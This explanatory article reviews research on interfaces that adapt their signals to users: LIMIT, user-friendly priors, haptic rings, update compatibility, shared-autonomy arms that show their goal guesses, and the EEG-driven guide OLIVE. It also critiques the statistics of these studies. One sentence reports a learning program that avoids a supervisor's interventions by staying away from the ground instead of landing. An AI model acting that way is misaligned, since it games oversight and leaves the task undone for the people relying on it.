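In the cup study, the researchers told each wearer that the sound meant a crush was coming. But some signals have no obvious meaning for a designer to announce. Suppose an autonomous car shows its driving style with an orange light on its roof. One driver may take a bright light to mean the car is aggressive and will merge in front of them, while another takes it to mean the car is cautious and will stay in its lane. An interface, the part of a machine that sends its signals, could try to learn how each driver interprets the light.

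*LIMIT* (Learning Interfaces to Maximize Information Transfer; Christie and Losey, 2023) describes a method in which the signals start with no agreed meanings and the program has no information about what the person is trying to do. The method relies on the assumption that if people understand the signals, their actions will vary with the information the signals convey. In the paper's main example, someone searches a room for a lost phone while carrying two strips of lights, and only the interface has the phone's location. If the person walks left when the phone is on the left and right when it is on the right, an observer could work out where the phone is by watching them.

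### What an action reveals

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. LIMIT aims to maximise

I(a; θ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, θ)

Here θ is the hidden information, such as the phone's location; s is the current situation, such as where the person is standing; and a is the person's next action. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the action given only the situation, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows where the phone is.

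Suppose the phone is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the interface shows blue for right and red for left, but the user reads the colours the other way round. In four searches, the user walks left after both blue lights and right after both red ones. From this record, a program can infer that the user takes blue to mean left. If the program also had the user's goal, it would swap the colours, and the next search would succeed.

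LIMIT doesn't have the goal, and its measure gives it no reason to swap:

| Phone on the right / left | User's response to blue / red | Information | Searches that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue / red | Left / right | 1 bit | None |
| Red / blue | Left / right | 1 bit | All |
| Blue / red | Either way at random | 0 bits | Half |

Before the swap, the user always walks away from the phone, so each walk reveals its location perfectly. Christie and Losey describe the same problem with the same two colours, but in their account the user makes the correction. The user sees at the end of each search where the phone was and can start reading the lights differently. If the user did this and a program with access to the goal also swapped the colours after the same failure, the user would misread the lights again, which is one hazard of having both sides learn.

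LIMIT can detect confusion. If a colour-blind user responds to red and green in the same way, their walking reveals nothing about the phone. This favours trying another contrast, such as a bright light against a dim one.

### Three networks and a loop

LIMIT can't calculate the mutual information directly, because it has no access to how the person chooses actions, and because positions, lights and movements vary continuously. It trains three small neural networks on a substitute. The signal chooser, R, takes the situation and the hidden information and produces a signal. The model of the human, M, takes the situation and a signal and predicts the person's action. The decoder, D, takes a short run of predicted positions and actions, τ, and tries to recover the hidden information from it. Training reduces the sum of two errors over past examples:

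L = Σ ‖a − M(s, R(s, θ))‖² + Σ ‖θ − D(τ)‖²

The first error is small when the modelled person sees the chooser's signal and does what the real person did. The second is small when different phone locations lead to actions that the decoder can tell apart.

Each search begins with a new location. At every step, the program draws a batch of past examples and adjusts all three networks to reduce the total error. It then shows a signal and records the person's action. Recent examples are exponentially more likely to enter the batch, so the program can adapt if the person starts to read the signals differently. In one simulation, the signals for a new user settled within ten searches.

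Neither error, as the paper defines it, uses the record of which signal the person saw. The first compares the person's action only with M's prediction for the signal R would choose now. In principle, R and M could drift together into a code that fits the person's past actions but not how the person reads the lights.

Christie and Losey first tested LIMIT with 37 people online, who guessed a phone's position from two coloured bars. Their guesses were closer with LIMIT's signals than with a random mapping. But the interface had trained on simulated people and didn't change during the study, so the study tested the signals it produced and not its ability to adapt.

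In a second study, 11 people used interfaces that did adapt to them. For comparison, they also used a program that searched for signals that led to good scores. That program, unlike LIMIT, received the scores. These are LIMIT's results relative to it:

| Task | Signal | Final error | Distance moved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a robot arm to a point on a line | Pitch of a note | No significant difference | Less | Less |
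| Find a spot in a room | Two strips of lights | Lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Correct a robot arm's height, angle and distance | Pressure in three air bags | No significant difference | Less | Less |

LIMIT did fairly well for a program without access to the scores. However, the statistical tests have the same weakness suspected in the cup study. They count repeated searches by the same person separately, so 11 people supplied 110 pairs of results in two of the tasks. Neither study included a sensible fixed code, such as one light strip for left and right and the other for near and far, so the results don't show that a learned code is better than one a designer could quickly write.

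LIMIT can also prompt unnecessary actions. Christie and Losey give the example of an interface that tells a driver about nearby cars and pedestrians. A driver going straight shouldn't react to someone walking on the opposite pavement, but LIMIT might learn signals that make the driver slow down, because a driver who always does the same thing provides no information.

### Why a scrambled code is harder to learn

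Suppose the autonomous car has five driving styles, from very cautious to very aggressive, and its light has five levels of brightness. There are 120 ways to pair them. Once a driver has learned the pairing, each of the 120 conveys the same amount of information, about 2.3 bits if the styles are equally common. But only two are orderly: the light gets steadily brighter as the car gets more aggressive, or steadily dimmer. A driver who expects an orderly code can tell which of the two it is after seeing one very aggressive car. With a scrambled code, the driver has to see four of the five styles to be sure of them all. Misjudging the brightness by one level also matters more, because the driver could mistake a very cautious car for a very aggressive one.

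Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, add such expectations to LIMIT. A prior here is an assumption about which signals people find natural before they have any experience of the interface. The new objective is to maximise

I(a; θ | s) − KL(π ‖ P₀)

where π is the interface's way of choosing signals, P₀ is the prior, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from P₀. In practice, the program adds a third error to the two that LIMIT already reduces.

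One version of this error represents proportionality, the expectation that a small change in the information should produce a small change in the signal. For every pair of values θ₁ and θ₂ it adds

e^(γ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²) × ‖R(s, θ₁) − R(s, θ₂)‖²

A negative γ gives the most weight to pairs of similar values, so the program pulls their signals together. A positive γ would give the most weight to pairs whose signals should look different. This error is smallest when every signal is identical, and only the decoder keeps the signals apart.

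The other version represents what Christie and colleagues call convexity, the expectation that opposite extremes of the information should have opposite signals. If the values of θ are centred on zero, the error is

‖R(s, θ) + R(s, −θ)‖²

which is zero when the signals for θ and −θ cancel out. This is weaker than a demand for order. With the five driving styles and the five levels of light both numbered from −2 to 2, eight of the 120 codes satisfy it perfectly, including one that shows level −2 for style 1 and level 1 for style 2. Still, a driver who can rule out the other 112 codes has much less to learn. Neural networks also tend towards smooth mappings, which probably makes the six disorderly ones less likely.

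Christie and colleagues compared the two versions in simulations of two tasks. A simulated person looked for a hidden treasure in one and tried to pass an autonomous car that signalled how it would change lanes in the other. The convexity version led to smaller errors and fewer collisions than the proportionality version, the score-based program, LIMIT itself, and either prior without LIMIT's learning (p < 0.001 in both tasks). The researchers left out a combination of the two priors because convexity spreads signals out while proportionality groups them together.

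The simulated people had already practised with an interface of the same kind as the one under test, which was meant to give them human-like expectations. This partly assumes the result being tested, so the results from real people matter more. Fifteen people did both tasks with the convexity version, LIMIT and the score-based program. The interface had a clear effect on error in the treasure task (F(3, 627) = 9.361, p < 0.001) and a borderline effect on collisions (F(3, 837) = 2.971, p reported as close to 0.05). The convexity version did best in both tasks. Participants rated its signals as more consistent in the treasure task, but the other differences in ratings were not significant.

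The tests again count repeated attempts by the same people separately, and the first number in brackets should be 2 for a comparison of three interfaces, so the exact p-values may be inaccurate. In the simulations, learning from the user improved on convexity alone. The human study had no interface with orderly signals that never changed, so the benefit for real people could have come mostly from the order.

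### Choosing the form and keeping the meaning

*A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer* (Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that lets users adapt the form of the signals instead. Soft rings inflate around the fingers and signal with four levels of pressure, three sizes of contact area or two speeds of pulsing. Users switch between these by reconnecting air tubes. The researchers fixed the meaning from the start by telling participants that a stronger signal meant a position further along.

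Here, mutual information helped to choose the hardware. For each configuration S, the program calculated

I(θ; s | S, ρ) = H(s | S, ρ) − H(s | θ, S, ρ)

where s now stands for the signal and ρ for how likely each message is in the task. The first term is larger for a display with many distinct signals. The second grows with the user's expected confusion, which the program estimated from how much the user said they liked each type of signal.

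Thirteen people guided a robot arm to a square on a four-by-four grid. In another task, they guided it to one of seven ingredients and then to one of three plates. Each person tried all three pairs of signal types. On the grid, they made smaller errors with the pair the program ranked first for them than with either of the others. With the ingredients, the first-ranked pair was reliably better only than the third-ranked one. Times didn't differ significantly. Participants rated the first-ranked pair higher for trust and clarity.

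The program ranked pressure with area first for nine people, pressure with pulsing for three, and area with pulsing for one. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues see this as evidence that one display doesn't suit everyone. They report that every participant did best with the pair the program ranked first for them.

The number of levels may explain much of the average benefit more simply. The grid has 16 squares, but pressure with area has only 12 combinations, pressure with pulsing has eight and area with pulsing has six. Even someone who felt every signal correctly would sometimes have had to guess, though least often with pressure and area. Giving everyone that pair would have shown how much the personal choice added. The program also made its choice only once, from preferences stated beforehand, and didn't learn from people's errors.

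### When an improvement breaks a habit

An interface that keeps learning will sometimes find a better signal after the person has got used to the old one. Switching to the new signal can cause problems, and the clearest evidence of them comes from research on advice, not signals. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game in which a program called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Workers could profit only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

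Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Workers earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than they would have with the old Marvin until they learned where the new errors were.

The rewards show how this can happen. Suppose the old Marvin is wrong about all blue squares, which make up a fifth of the objects, and a worker has learned to accept its advice on everything else. The worker earns an average of 3.2 cents a round. The new Marvin gets blue squares right but is wrong about red circles, which make up 15 per cent of the objects. The worker still ignores Marvin on blue squares and now accepts its errors on red circles, so the average drops to 0.2 cents. Once the worker has relearned when to accept Marvin's advice, it rises to 3.4 cents. Each round of the old habit costs the worker 3 cents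 compared with the old Marvin, and it takes 15 rounds after relearning to earn that back.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. They retrained ordinary prediction programs with more data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Accuracy improved each time, but compatibility was only between 40 and 76 per cent. To raise it, they add an extra penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but reaching high compatibility reduced it more.

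*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) later fitted the penalty to each user and reported a better trade-off with accuracy. This makes sense, because an error matters less to someone who never relied on the program in that kind of case. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that updates to language models also make some correct answers wrong. They trained a small add-on to imitate the new model where the add-on's own predictions are correct and the old model where they aren't, which reduced such losses by up to 40 per cent. They argue that if an update can't correct a mistake, it should leave the mistake unchanged, because users may have found ways to work around it.

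Users may not notice that an update has made a system worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct a simulated agent and then, in most conditions, choose between its old and new behaviour. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions in the situation they had just corrected chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw both where the versions' scores differed most. An interface could likewise introduce a new signal by showing it beside the old one in a case where the difference matters.

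Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for when users can't understand how or why an update changed a system. He warns that the relearning period could be dangerous in settings such as medicine. He also points out that copies of a system can diverge when each learns from local data, so a doctor who works at two hospitals may get different answers about identical patients. Personalised signals would have the same drawback for anyone who borrows a colleague's device.

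### Who should do the adapting

The case for changing the interface is strongest when the person can't adapt to it. Someone who can't feel the difference between two pressures may never learn a code that depends on it, however orderly the code is. But someone who reads the lights backwards and walks away from the phone twice can start reading them the other way.

Asking the user may be quicker than either. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots, distinguishes personalisation, in which the robot infers what suits an individual, from customisation, in which the user sets it. With two colours, asking the user which one means "left" before the first search would be enough. Inference is more useful when people can't easily say what they expect, as with the pressure in three air bags.

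Whether a signal should be personalized also depends on who else perceives it. A ring on someone's finger can use a code that suits only that person. A light on a car roof is a poor candidate because several drivers see it at once, and it can't be bright for one and dark for another. Drivers also meet many different cars, so a shared convention that they learn once would probably serve them better, as it does with brake lights.

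If an interface adapts, it should make its large changes early, while the person has little to unlearn. After that, it could use the penalty that Bansal and colleagues propose to avoid changing signals the person already reads correctly. This would require knowing whether the person's actions were right, which LIMIT does not need to know.

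## A robot arm that shows its guess about the user's goal

With LIMIT, the interface had information that the person needed, such as where the phone was, but with an assistive robot arm, the user has the information. If the user wants a fork, for example, the arm's program has to work that out from a few pushes on a joystick. If the program then displays its guess, the user reacts to the display, which somewhat changes what the next push means.

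In shared autonomy, a person and a program control the same movement together. An arm with six or seven joints is tiring to steer with a joystick, so the program guesses what the user is reaching for and adds its own command:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × program's command

Here α is the program's share of control. If the program guesses the user's goal correctly, the user can let go early and the arm will finish the reach. If it guesses wrong, the user has to work against the arm and may not realise why.

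### Working out the goal from the joystick

The program starts with a list of possible goals and gives each one a probability. After every input, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | input) ∝ P(input | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P(input | goal) comes from a model of how someone with that goal would move the joystick. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, start from a common model that gives every input a cost:

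cost = change in distance to the goal + effort

The model treats cheap inputs as more likely:

P(input | goal) = e^(−β × cost) / (sum of e^(−β × cost) over all possible inputs)

where β expresses how consistently people choose the cheapest input.

Suppose a fork lies to the left and a spoon to the right, both are equally likely goals, and β is 1. At each step the user can push one unit left, push one unit right, or let go. For someone who wants the fork, pushing left takes one unit of effort and brings the arm one unit closer, so effort minus progress is 0. It is also 0 for letting go, and 2 for pushing right. The model gives pushing left and letting go a probability of 47 per cent each, and pushing right 6 per cent. For someone who wants the spoon, the probabilities for left and right are swapped. A push to the left is therefore about 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants the fork as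 from someone who wants the spoon, and it raises the fork's probability from 50 to 88 per cent.

If the user then lets go, the fork's probability stays at 88 per cent, because the model assigns letting go the same probability for either goal. That makes sense when the user can't see the guess, because they may be waiting to see what the arm does.

### When letting go becomes an answer

Hoegerman and colleagues first tested whether a display changes what people do. Twenty-five people online watched an animated arm start to move, then chose whether to steer it towards a green square or let it continue. They were more likely to let it continue when they could see the probability the program gave each object of being the goal (p < 0.005). Ten people then steered a real arm to a green cube and needed less input with the display than without it (p < 0.005), although that statistical test counted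 each person's three layouts as separate results.

Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people step in when a displayed guess is wrong and let go when it is right. The two tests they report more directly support the claim that people let go, since people did less in both. The idea that not acting can be evidence is older. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it, and that the robot could learn from that choice.

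The new learning rule multiplies the effort by the probability on display:

cost = change in distance to the goal + P(goal) × effort

If the display gives the fork 88 per cent, effort counts almost fully for a user who wants the fork, because the arm is already heading there. For a user who wants the spoon, effort counts for only 12 per cent, because it's worth pushing to correct the arm. These are the fork's probabilities after the user's next action, starting from 88 per cent:

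| Next action | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Push left, towards the fork | 98% | 98% |
| Let go | 88% | 92% |
| Push right, towards the spoon | 50% | 43% |

Letting go of the joystick is now evidence for the fork, because the model assigns it a 44 per cent chance if the user wants the fork and 27 per cent if they want the spoon. A push to the right is stronger evidence than before, because the user makes it after seeing the guess. If the user stays off the joystick for two more steps, the estimated probability that they want the fork rises to 95 and then 97 per cent.

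This example uses the full formula, but Hoegerman and colleagues update the probabilities with a shortcut that leaves out the division by the sum. With the shortcut, letting go has a cost of 0 for every goal, so the probabilities don't change. Silence then takes effect through α, which sets the program's share of control. That share grows with every step without input, up to a limit, and shrinks when the user pushes.

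### Learning, communication and both

Twelve people then used a real arm for three kitchen tasks, such as taking salt or pepper to a plate and putting it back. They did each task under three conditions, in random order: learning alone (the old rule and no display), communication alone (the old rule with a display), and both (the new rule with a display). With learning and communication combined, people gave less input in all three tasks (p < 0.001 for each) and finished sooner. They also rated this version easier to control, more helpful, and better at predicting their goals and adapting to them.

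The paper reports only one test of user input per task, although there were two alternatives for comparison, so it's unclear how much the new rule added to the effect of the display. The arm's growing share of control could also explain the result, because an arm that takes over when the user lets go will need fewer inputs whatever its learning rule. The study had no version that combined this takeover with the old rule.

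A display can help even when the robot's method of inferring the goal stays the same. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, kept that method fixed while 25 people used an arm to stack shelves and sort recycling. The arm showed its guess on a tablet or spoke it aloud, giving either its top guess alone or its confidence in several. With all four displays, the guess matched the user's goal more of the time and changed less often than with no display, and the four didn't differ significantly. Presumably people steered more clearly once they could tell the guess was wrong. Trust rose significantly only when the tablet showed the top guess alone, and only in the more cluttered sorting task.

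### When silence misleads

The new rule assumes that the user has looked at the display, understood it, and would object if the guess were wrong. But a user may also let go of the joystick because they have turned away to answer a question. Suppose the user wanted the spoon and first pushed left by mistake. Immediately afterwards, one push to the right is enough to make the spoon the more likely goal, but after three steps of inattention the user needs two pushes.

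The guess also partly reinforces itself. When the user stays silent, the displayed probability rises, and the higher probability makes the next silence count as stronger evidence. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) avoided a related loop in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* by updating the guess only from the user's commands, not from the robot's own assistance.

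A program could allow for inattention by assuming, for example, that the user is distracted half the time and then lets go whatever the goal. The first silent step would then raise the probability that the goal is the fork to 89 per cent instead of 92. But it is hard to know how likely a particular user is to be distracted at a particular moment.

Fatigue can also make a user's silence weaker evidence that the robot has guessed the goal correctly. In the model of human behaviour in *MILE* (2025), people who find it hard to step in do so only when the robot's action is much worse than their own would be. Many people who need an assistive arm have motor impairments that can make stepping in hard, so their silence may be the weakest evidence.

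Silence can also mean that the user is waiting. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to take over after progress had stalled, not at the first poor move. Novices in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) likewise relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. Showing the arm's guess might shorten the wait, because the user could see the mistake before the arm had gone far wrong.

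*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that users of a mostly reliable system can stop noticing when it fails. People may also stay silent with a robot they have little reason to trust. For *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 60 people supervise an arm placing coloured shapes in holes, and told them, falsely, that it was learning from their corrections. When the arm was usually wrong, people failed to correct 11 per cent of the mistakes it was about to make, compared with 3 per cent when it was usually right. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that people gave the poor arm the benefit of the doubt and held the good one to a higher standard.

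Those rates imply that silence was far less reliable with the poor arm. The poor arm was heading for a mistake in 48 of its 64 trials, so each person let about five mistakes pass, along with nearly all of the 16 good placements. About one in four uncorrected trials therefore failed, compared with about one in a hundred for the good arm. Wang and colleagues instead report that 4 per cent of uncorrected trials failed with the poor arm and 7 per cent with the good one, and they advise more caution about silence when a robot is highly competent. Those figures and that advice are hard to reconcile with the other rates.

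A robot can learn to avoid its supervisor's corrections without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a landing task in which a program can avoid interventions by landing successfully or by staying away from the ground.

It may be safer for the robot to ask the user. In the system that Mullen and colleagues built, a headset shows the likely goals, and a wristband squeezes the user's wrist when the robot is unsure, then vibrates to suggest which way to steer. While also doing a second task, participants spent less time monitoring the robot and taught it more efficiently with this combination than with single types of signal. But the wristband prompts the user only when the robot is unsure, so it doesn't warn them when the robot is confident but wrong.

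### Showing the guess through movement and force

Showing the guess on a screen takes the user's eyes off the arm. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the arm's path as the signal. The arm swung wide of the direct route to make clear that it wasn't heading for a neighbouring object. In a simulation with two possible goals, 20 people identified the program's guess in 54 per cent of trials with direct movement, barely better than chance, and in 96 per cent with moderately exaggerated movement. With a real arm and 15 people, exaggeration reduced control effort by 27 per cent but lengthened the task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The arm took full control whenever the user let go. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test confident wrong guesses, which clear and forceful movement could make harder to ignore.

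Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, changed how the arm responds to being steered. When the program's confidence is below a threshold, the arm resists motion as if moving through a thick liquid, with the least resistance in the direction the program favours. With the study's settings, and confidence at half the threshold, an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second would meet 1 newton of added resistance in that direction, 2 at right angles to it and 3 in the opposite direction. Above the threshold, the resistance is replaced by a spring-like pull towards the position set by the combined commands. The pull is strongest when the operator steers the way the program favours. An operator using an ordinary game controller notices these forces through how sluggishly or readily the arm responds.

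In both modes, the difference between directions grows with the program's confidence. But according to the published formulas, it falls to zero at the threshold before growing again. An operator whose goal is hard to read might therefore lose the directional signal just as the program becomes more certain.

Twelve people each grasped objects in 36 trials, using a game controller in some and a haptic device in others. In some trials they kept one goal, and in others a sound was their cue to switch to another object, or to switch and then switch back. They finished faster with the forces than with ordinary shared autonomy or no assistance, and spent less time making fine adjustments near the object. Ten of the twelve preferred the version with forces.

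Chen and colleagues measured disagreement as 1 minus the average cosine of the angle between the user's and the program's commands. This measure is 0 when the commands point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The forces reduced disagreement significantly, but ordinary shared autonomy did not. When users went back and forth between objects, ordinary shared autonomy produced more disagreement than no assistance.

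Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean better understanding, though, because a user who gives in to a pull towards the wrong object counts as agreeing. The program infers the goal partly from how closely the user's commands match its own, so giving in would strengthen the wrong guess, as silence can.

The safety result concerned singularities, postures in which an arm can no longer move freely in every direction and may behave unpredictably. The arm stayed further from singularities with the forces. But Chen and colleagues had added a separate force to keep it away from them, so we can learn little from the result about whether showing the guess makes an arm safer.

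### Correcting the wrong chair leg

If a user misreads what a robot is trying to do, a correction can mislead the robot as easily as silence. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) includes its own experiment, in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. When the arm went wrong, they stopped it and moved it by hand to the right place, and the program added the correction to its training examples.

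Each person taught the arm in three conditions, with the order balanced across participants. In the first, the only feedback was the arm's movement. In the second, a computer screen also marked the points the arm had learned to reach, in green where the program's confidence was high and red where it was low. The program estimated confidence by training several models on the same corrections and checking whether they agreed. In the third, an augmented-reality headset showed the markers in the room, and an inflatable wristband squeezed when the arm approached a point where confidence was low.

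With movement alone, people misread which chair leg the arm was working on 35 per cent of the time. If the arm reached badly for the left-hand leg, for example, they might drag it to the right-hand one and so train the program on the wrong part of the task. With either display, they never made this mistake. The arm placed the legs more accurately after training with the screen than after training with movement alone (p < 0.05), and most accurately after training with the headset and wristband (p < 0.001 against either alternative).

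The arm learned best when people used the headset and wristband, but the experiment can't separate the two devices' contributions because people always used them together. Participants gave the screen the highest average preference, and only the screen earned significantly more trust than movement alone. Several participants said the headset was heavy and uncomfortable.

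## A visual guide that learns its targets from the user's shots and brain signals

In the shared-control studies, the robot arm had a short list of objects the user might want and learned from the user's joystick input. OLIVE, a system that researchers at Columbia University described in August 2026, has to judge dozens of moving objects at once. It learns from each object's appearance, which objects the user shoots, and the user's brain activity when they first look at each one. It then highlights the objects it predicts the user is after.

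The researchers tested OLIVE in a shooting game. The player wore a mixed-reality headset with eye tracking and 20 electrodes on the scalp, and defended a mothership from a fixed position. Five types of spaceship flew past, and one type, about 30 per cent of the ships, was the target. The player saw a model of the target before each round, but OLIVE had no access to it. A destroyed ship gave off red smoke if it had been a target and green smoke if it hadn't.

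The gun took a second to recharge, and the hardest rounds had about 24 targets, so the player couldn't deal with them all. OLIVE used a second camera to sweep the parts of the scene the player wasn't looking at, but it had to learn what to look for, which the player already knew.

### Adding up the evidence

For the images, OLIVE uses CLIP, an existing model that scores how well a picture matches a description. Instead of a written description, OLIVE gives CLIP a list of adjustable numbers, called a virtual prompt, which comes to represent "target" as the round goes on.

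The brain evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. EEG typically shows a positive wave towards the back of the head 300 to 600 milliseconds after people's eyes land on something they are searching for. Before playing, each participant searched still pictures for targets while a program learned to recognise that person's response. In the game, only the first glance at each ship counts, so repeated glances can't inflate the evidence.

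OLIVE combines the evidence as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 per cent, positive above it and negative below. Independent pieces of evidence can then simply be added. Here is how the belief about one ship might build up, with invented readings:

| Evidence | Adds | Total | Probability that the ship is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of ships are targets | −0.85 | −0.85 | 30% |
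| Image score of 60% | +0.41 | −0.44 | 39% |
| Target-like brain response | +0.80 | +0.36 | 59% |
| Player shoots it | +1.73 | +2.09 | 89% |

A shot adds log(α/β), where α is the chance that the player shoots a ship that is a target and β is the chance that they shoot one that isn't. OLIVE starts with α = 0.85 and β = 0.15, so a shot initially adds 1.73. It makes no adjustment for a ship the player leaves alone, because the player may not have reached it yet. This is more cautious than the robot arm's rule, under which letting go of the joystick counted as agreement.

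The brain response adds

q × (ν₊ − ν₋) / σ² × (y − (ν₊ + ν₋) / 2)

where y is the decoding program's reading for this glance, ν₊ and ν₋ are its average readings for targets and non-targets, σ² is the variance of the readings, and q is a weight for their quality. The 0.80 in the table comes from a reading of 0.7, averages of 0.6 and 0.4, a variance of 0.04 and a quality of 0.8.

Finally, OLIVE shifts the log-odds of all ships by the same amount so that the average probability is 30 per cent. Without this step, a scene full of non-targets could push every probability towards zero.

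### Deciding how much each source is worth

Some players shoot carelessly, and some EEG recordings are noisy. OLIVE therefore re-estimates how reliable each source is every time the player shoots or looks at a new ship.

Suppose it has seen 20 ships, its beliefs add up to six targets, and the player has shot five ships. Suppose also that the starting values of α and β count as much as two extra ships of each kind. If OLIVE's beliefs about the five shot ships add up to four targets, α becomes (4 + 1.7) / 8, or 0.71, and β becomes (1 + 0.3) / 16, or 0.08. A shot is now worth about 2.2 instead of 1.73. If those beliefs add up to only two targets, a shot is worth about 0.8, and the ship in the table would end at 76 per cent instead of 89. (A further step, left out here, pulls α and β together while data are scarce.)

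OLIVE treats the EEG similarly. If the average readings for targets and non-targets move closer together, each reading adds less evidence. OLIVE never reverses the meaning of either source, so a shot can become worthless as evidence but can't count against a ship being a target.

OLIVE then slightly adjusts the virtual prompt to move the image scores closer to the combined beliefs. The ship in the example has exploded by this time, but OLIVE still learns from its picture to give similar pictures a higher score. Other ships of that type, including ones behind the player, then become more likely targets.

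OLIVE never receives the correct answers. It evaluates the player's shots against estimates based partly on those same shots, which works only if its sources of information tend to contain different errors. The errors may coincide, however, because a player who mistakes a ship for a target could produce both a target-like brain response and a shot, and OLIVE would count that mistake twice. In live play, a highlight can also prompt a shot, which OLIVE then treats as evidence that the highlight was correct.

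A machine's help is also less useful if it duplicates what the person already knows, and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes a similar argument about overlapping evidence. OLIVE's help overlaps heavily with the player's own knowledge because it learns what a target is from the player's reactions. It can hardly correct a player who has the wrong type of ship in mind, but it can help by finding more ships of the type the player already recognises.

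### When the guide stays silent

OLIVE shows no cues until its beliefs separate. It smooths them over time and compares the median ship with the ship at the 90th percentile. If their probabilities differ by less than 0.01, nothing appears. Otherwise, the four most likely targets get a full-strength highlight, and other ships above the median get a fainter cue whose strength is

(belief − median) / (90th percentile − median)

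A line at the edge of the view points to ships outside it. If the player aims close to a highlighted ship, its outline changes colour, and pulling the trigger destroys it even if the aim is not exact. To prevent flicker, a ship joins the top group when it reaches fourth place but leaves only when it falls below sixth.

The threshold of 0.01 is low. A ship at 40 per cent gets a half-strength cue when the median is 20 per cent and the 90th percentile is 60 per cent, and a ship at 30 per cent gets the same cue when the median is 29 per cent and the 90th percentile is 31 per cent. The top four ships get full highlights in both cases. The strength of a cue therefore depends on how a ship compares with the others at that moment, so a player can't tell from the cue whether it shows an early guess or a well-supported belief.

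The assumed share of targets can affect whether any cues appear, although the researchers say it never affects the guidance. Changing it shifts every ship's log-odds equally, which preserves their order but changes the gaps between their probabilities. For example, log-odds of −5.5 and −4.5 correspond to probabilities of 0.4 and 1.1 per cent, which are too close for cues. Adding 4 to both log-odds raises the probabilities to 18 and 38 per cent.

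The reason for staying silent is that an uncertain guide misleads. But a person may read something into silence too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. A program gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For one group, the researchers replaced the harmful predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions where the program was nearly always wrong:

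| | No program | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the increase in unneeded treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference.

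OLIVE also highlights only some objects, so a player might skip a real target because it isn't highlighted. The total number of hits wouldn't show this.

Uncertainty may also be the wrong basis for deciding when a machine should show information. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, prove that when a machine can show information only some of the time, the best rule is to show it where it most reduces the person's expected error. They estimate this reduction from cases that some people judged with the information and others without it. When people judged whether emails were real or fraudulent, they were right about 79 per cent of the time without a program's prediction and 76 per cent with it. Showing the prediction for the 30 per cent of emails where it should help most raised accuracy to about 81 per cent. Showing it in the most uncertain cases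 never did better than showing nothing.

They then compared their rule with letting people request the information, in two studies with a total of 545 participants. Accuracy on noisy images was higher with the rule (80 per cent against 77), but there was no significant difference for emails. People followed the email advice 85 per cent of the time when it arrived unrequested and 96 per cent of the time when they had requested it.

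A similar rule might change which ships OLIVE highlights. Suppose one ship is 95 per cent likely to be a target, but the player is already aiming at it, so a highlight raises the chance of a shot only from 90 to 95 per cent. Another ship is 70 per cent likely to be a target but is behind the player, and a highlight raises the chance of a shot from 10 to 60 per cent. OLIVE ranks the first ship higher, although highlighting it adds only about 0.05 hits on average, while highlighting the second adds 0.35 hits and 0.15 mistaken shots.

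### Four correct highlights for ten seconds

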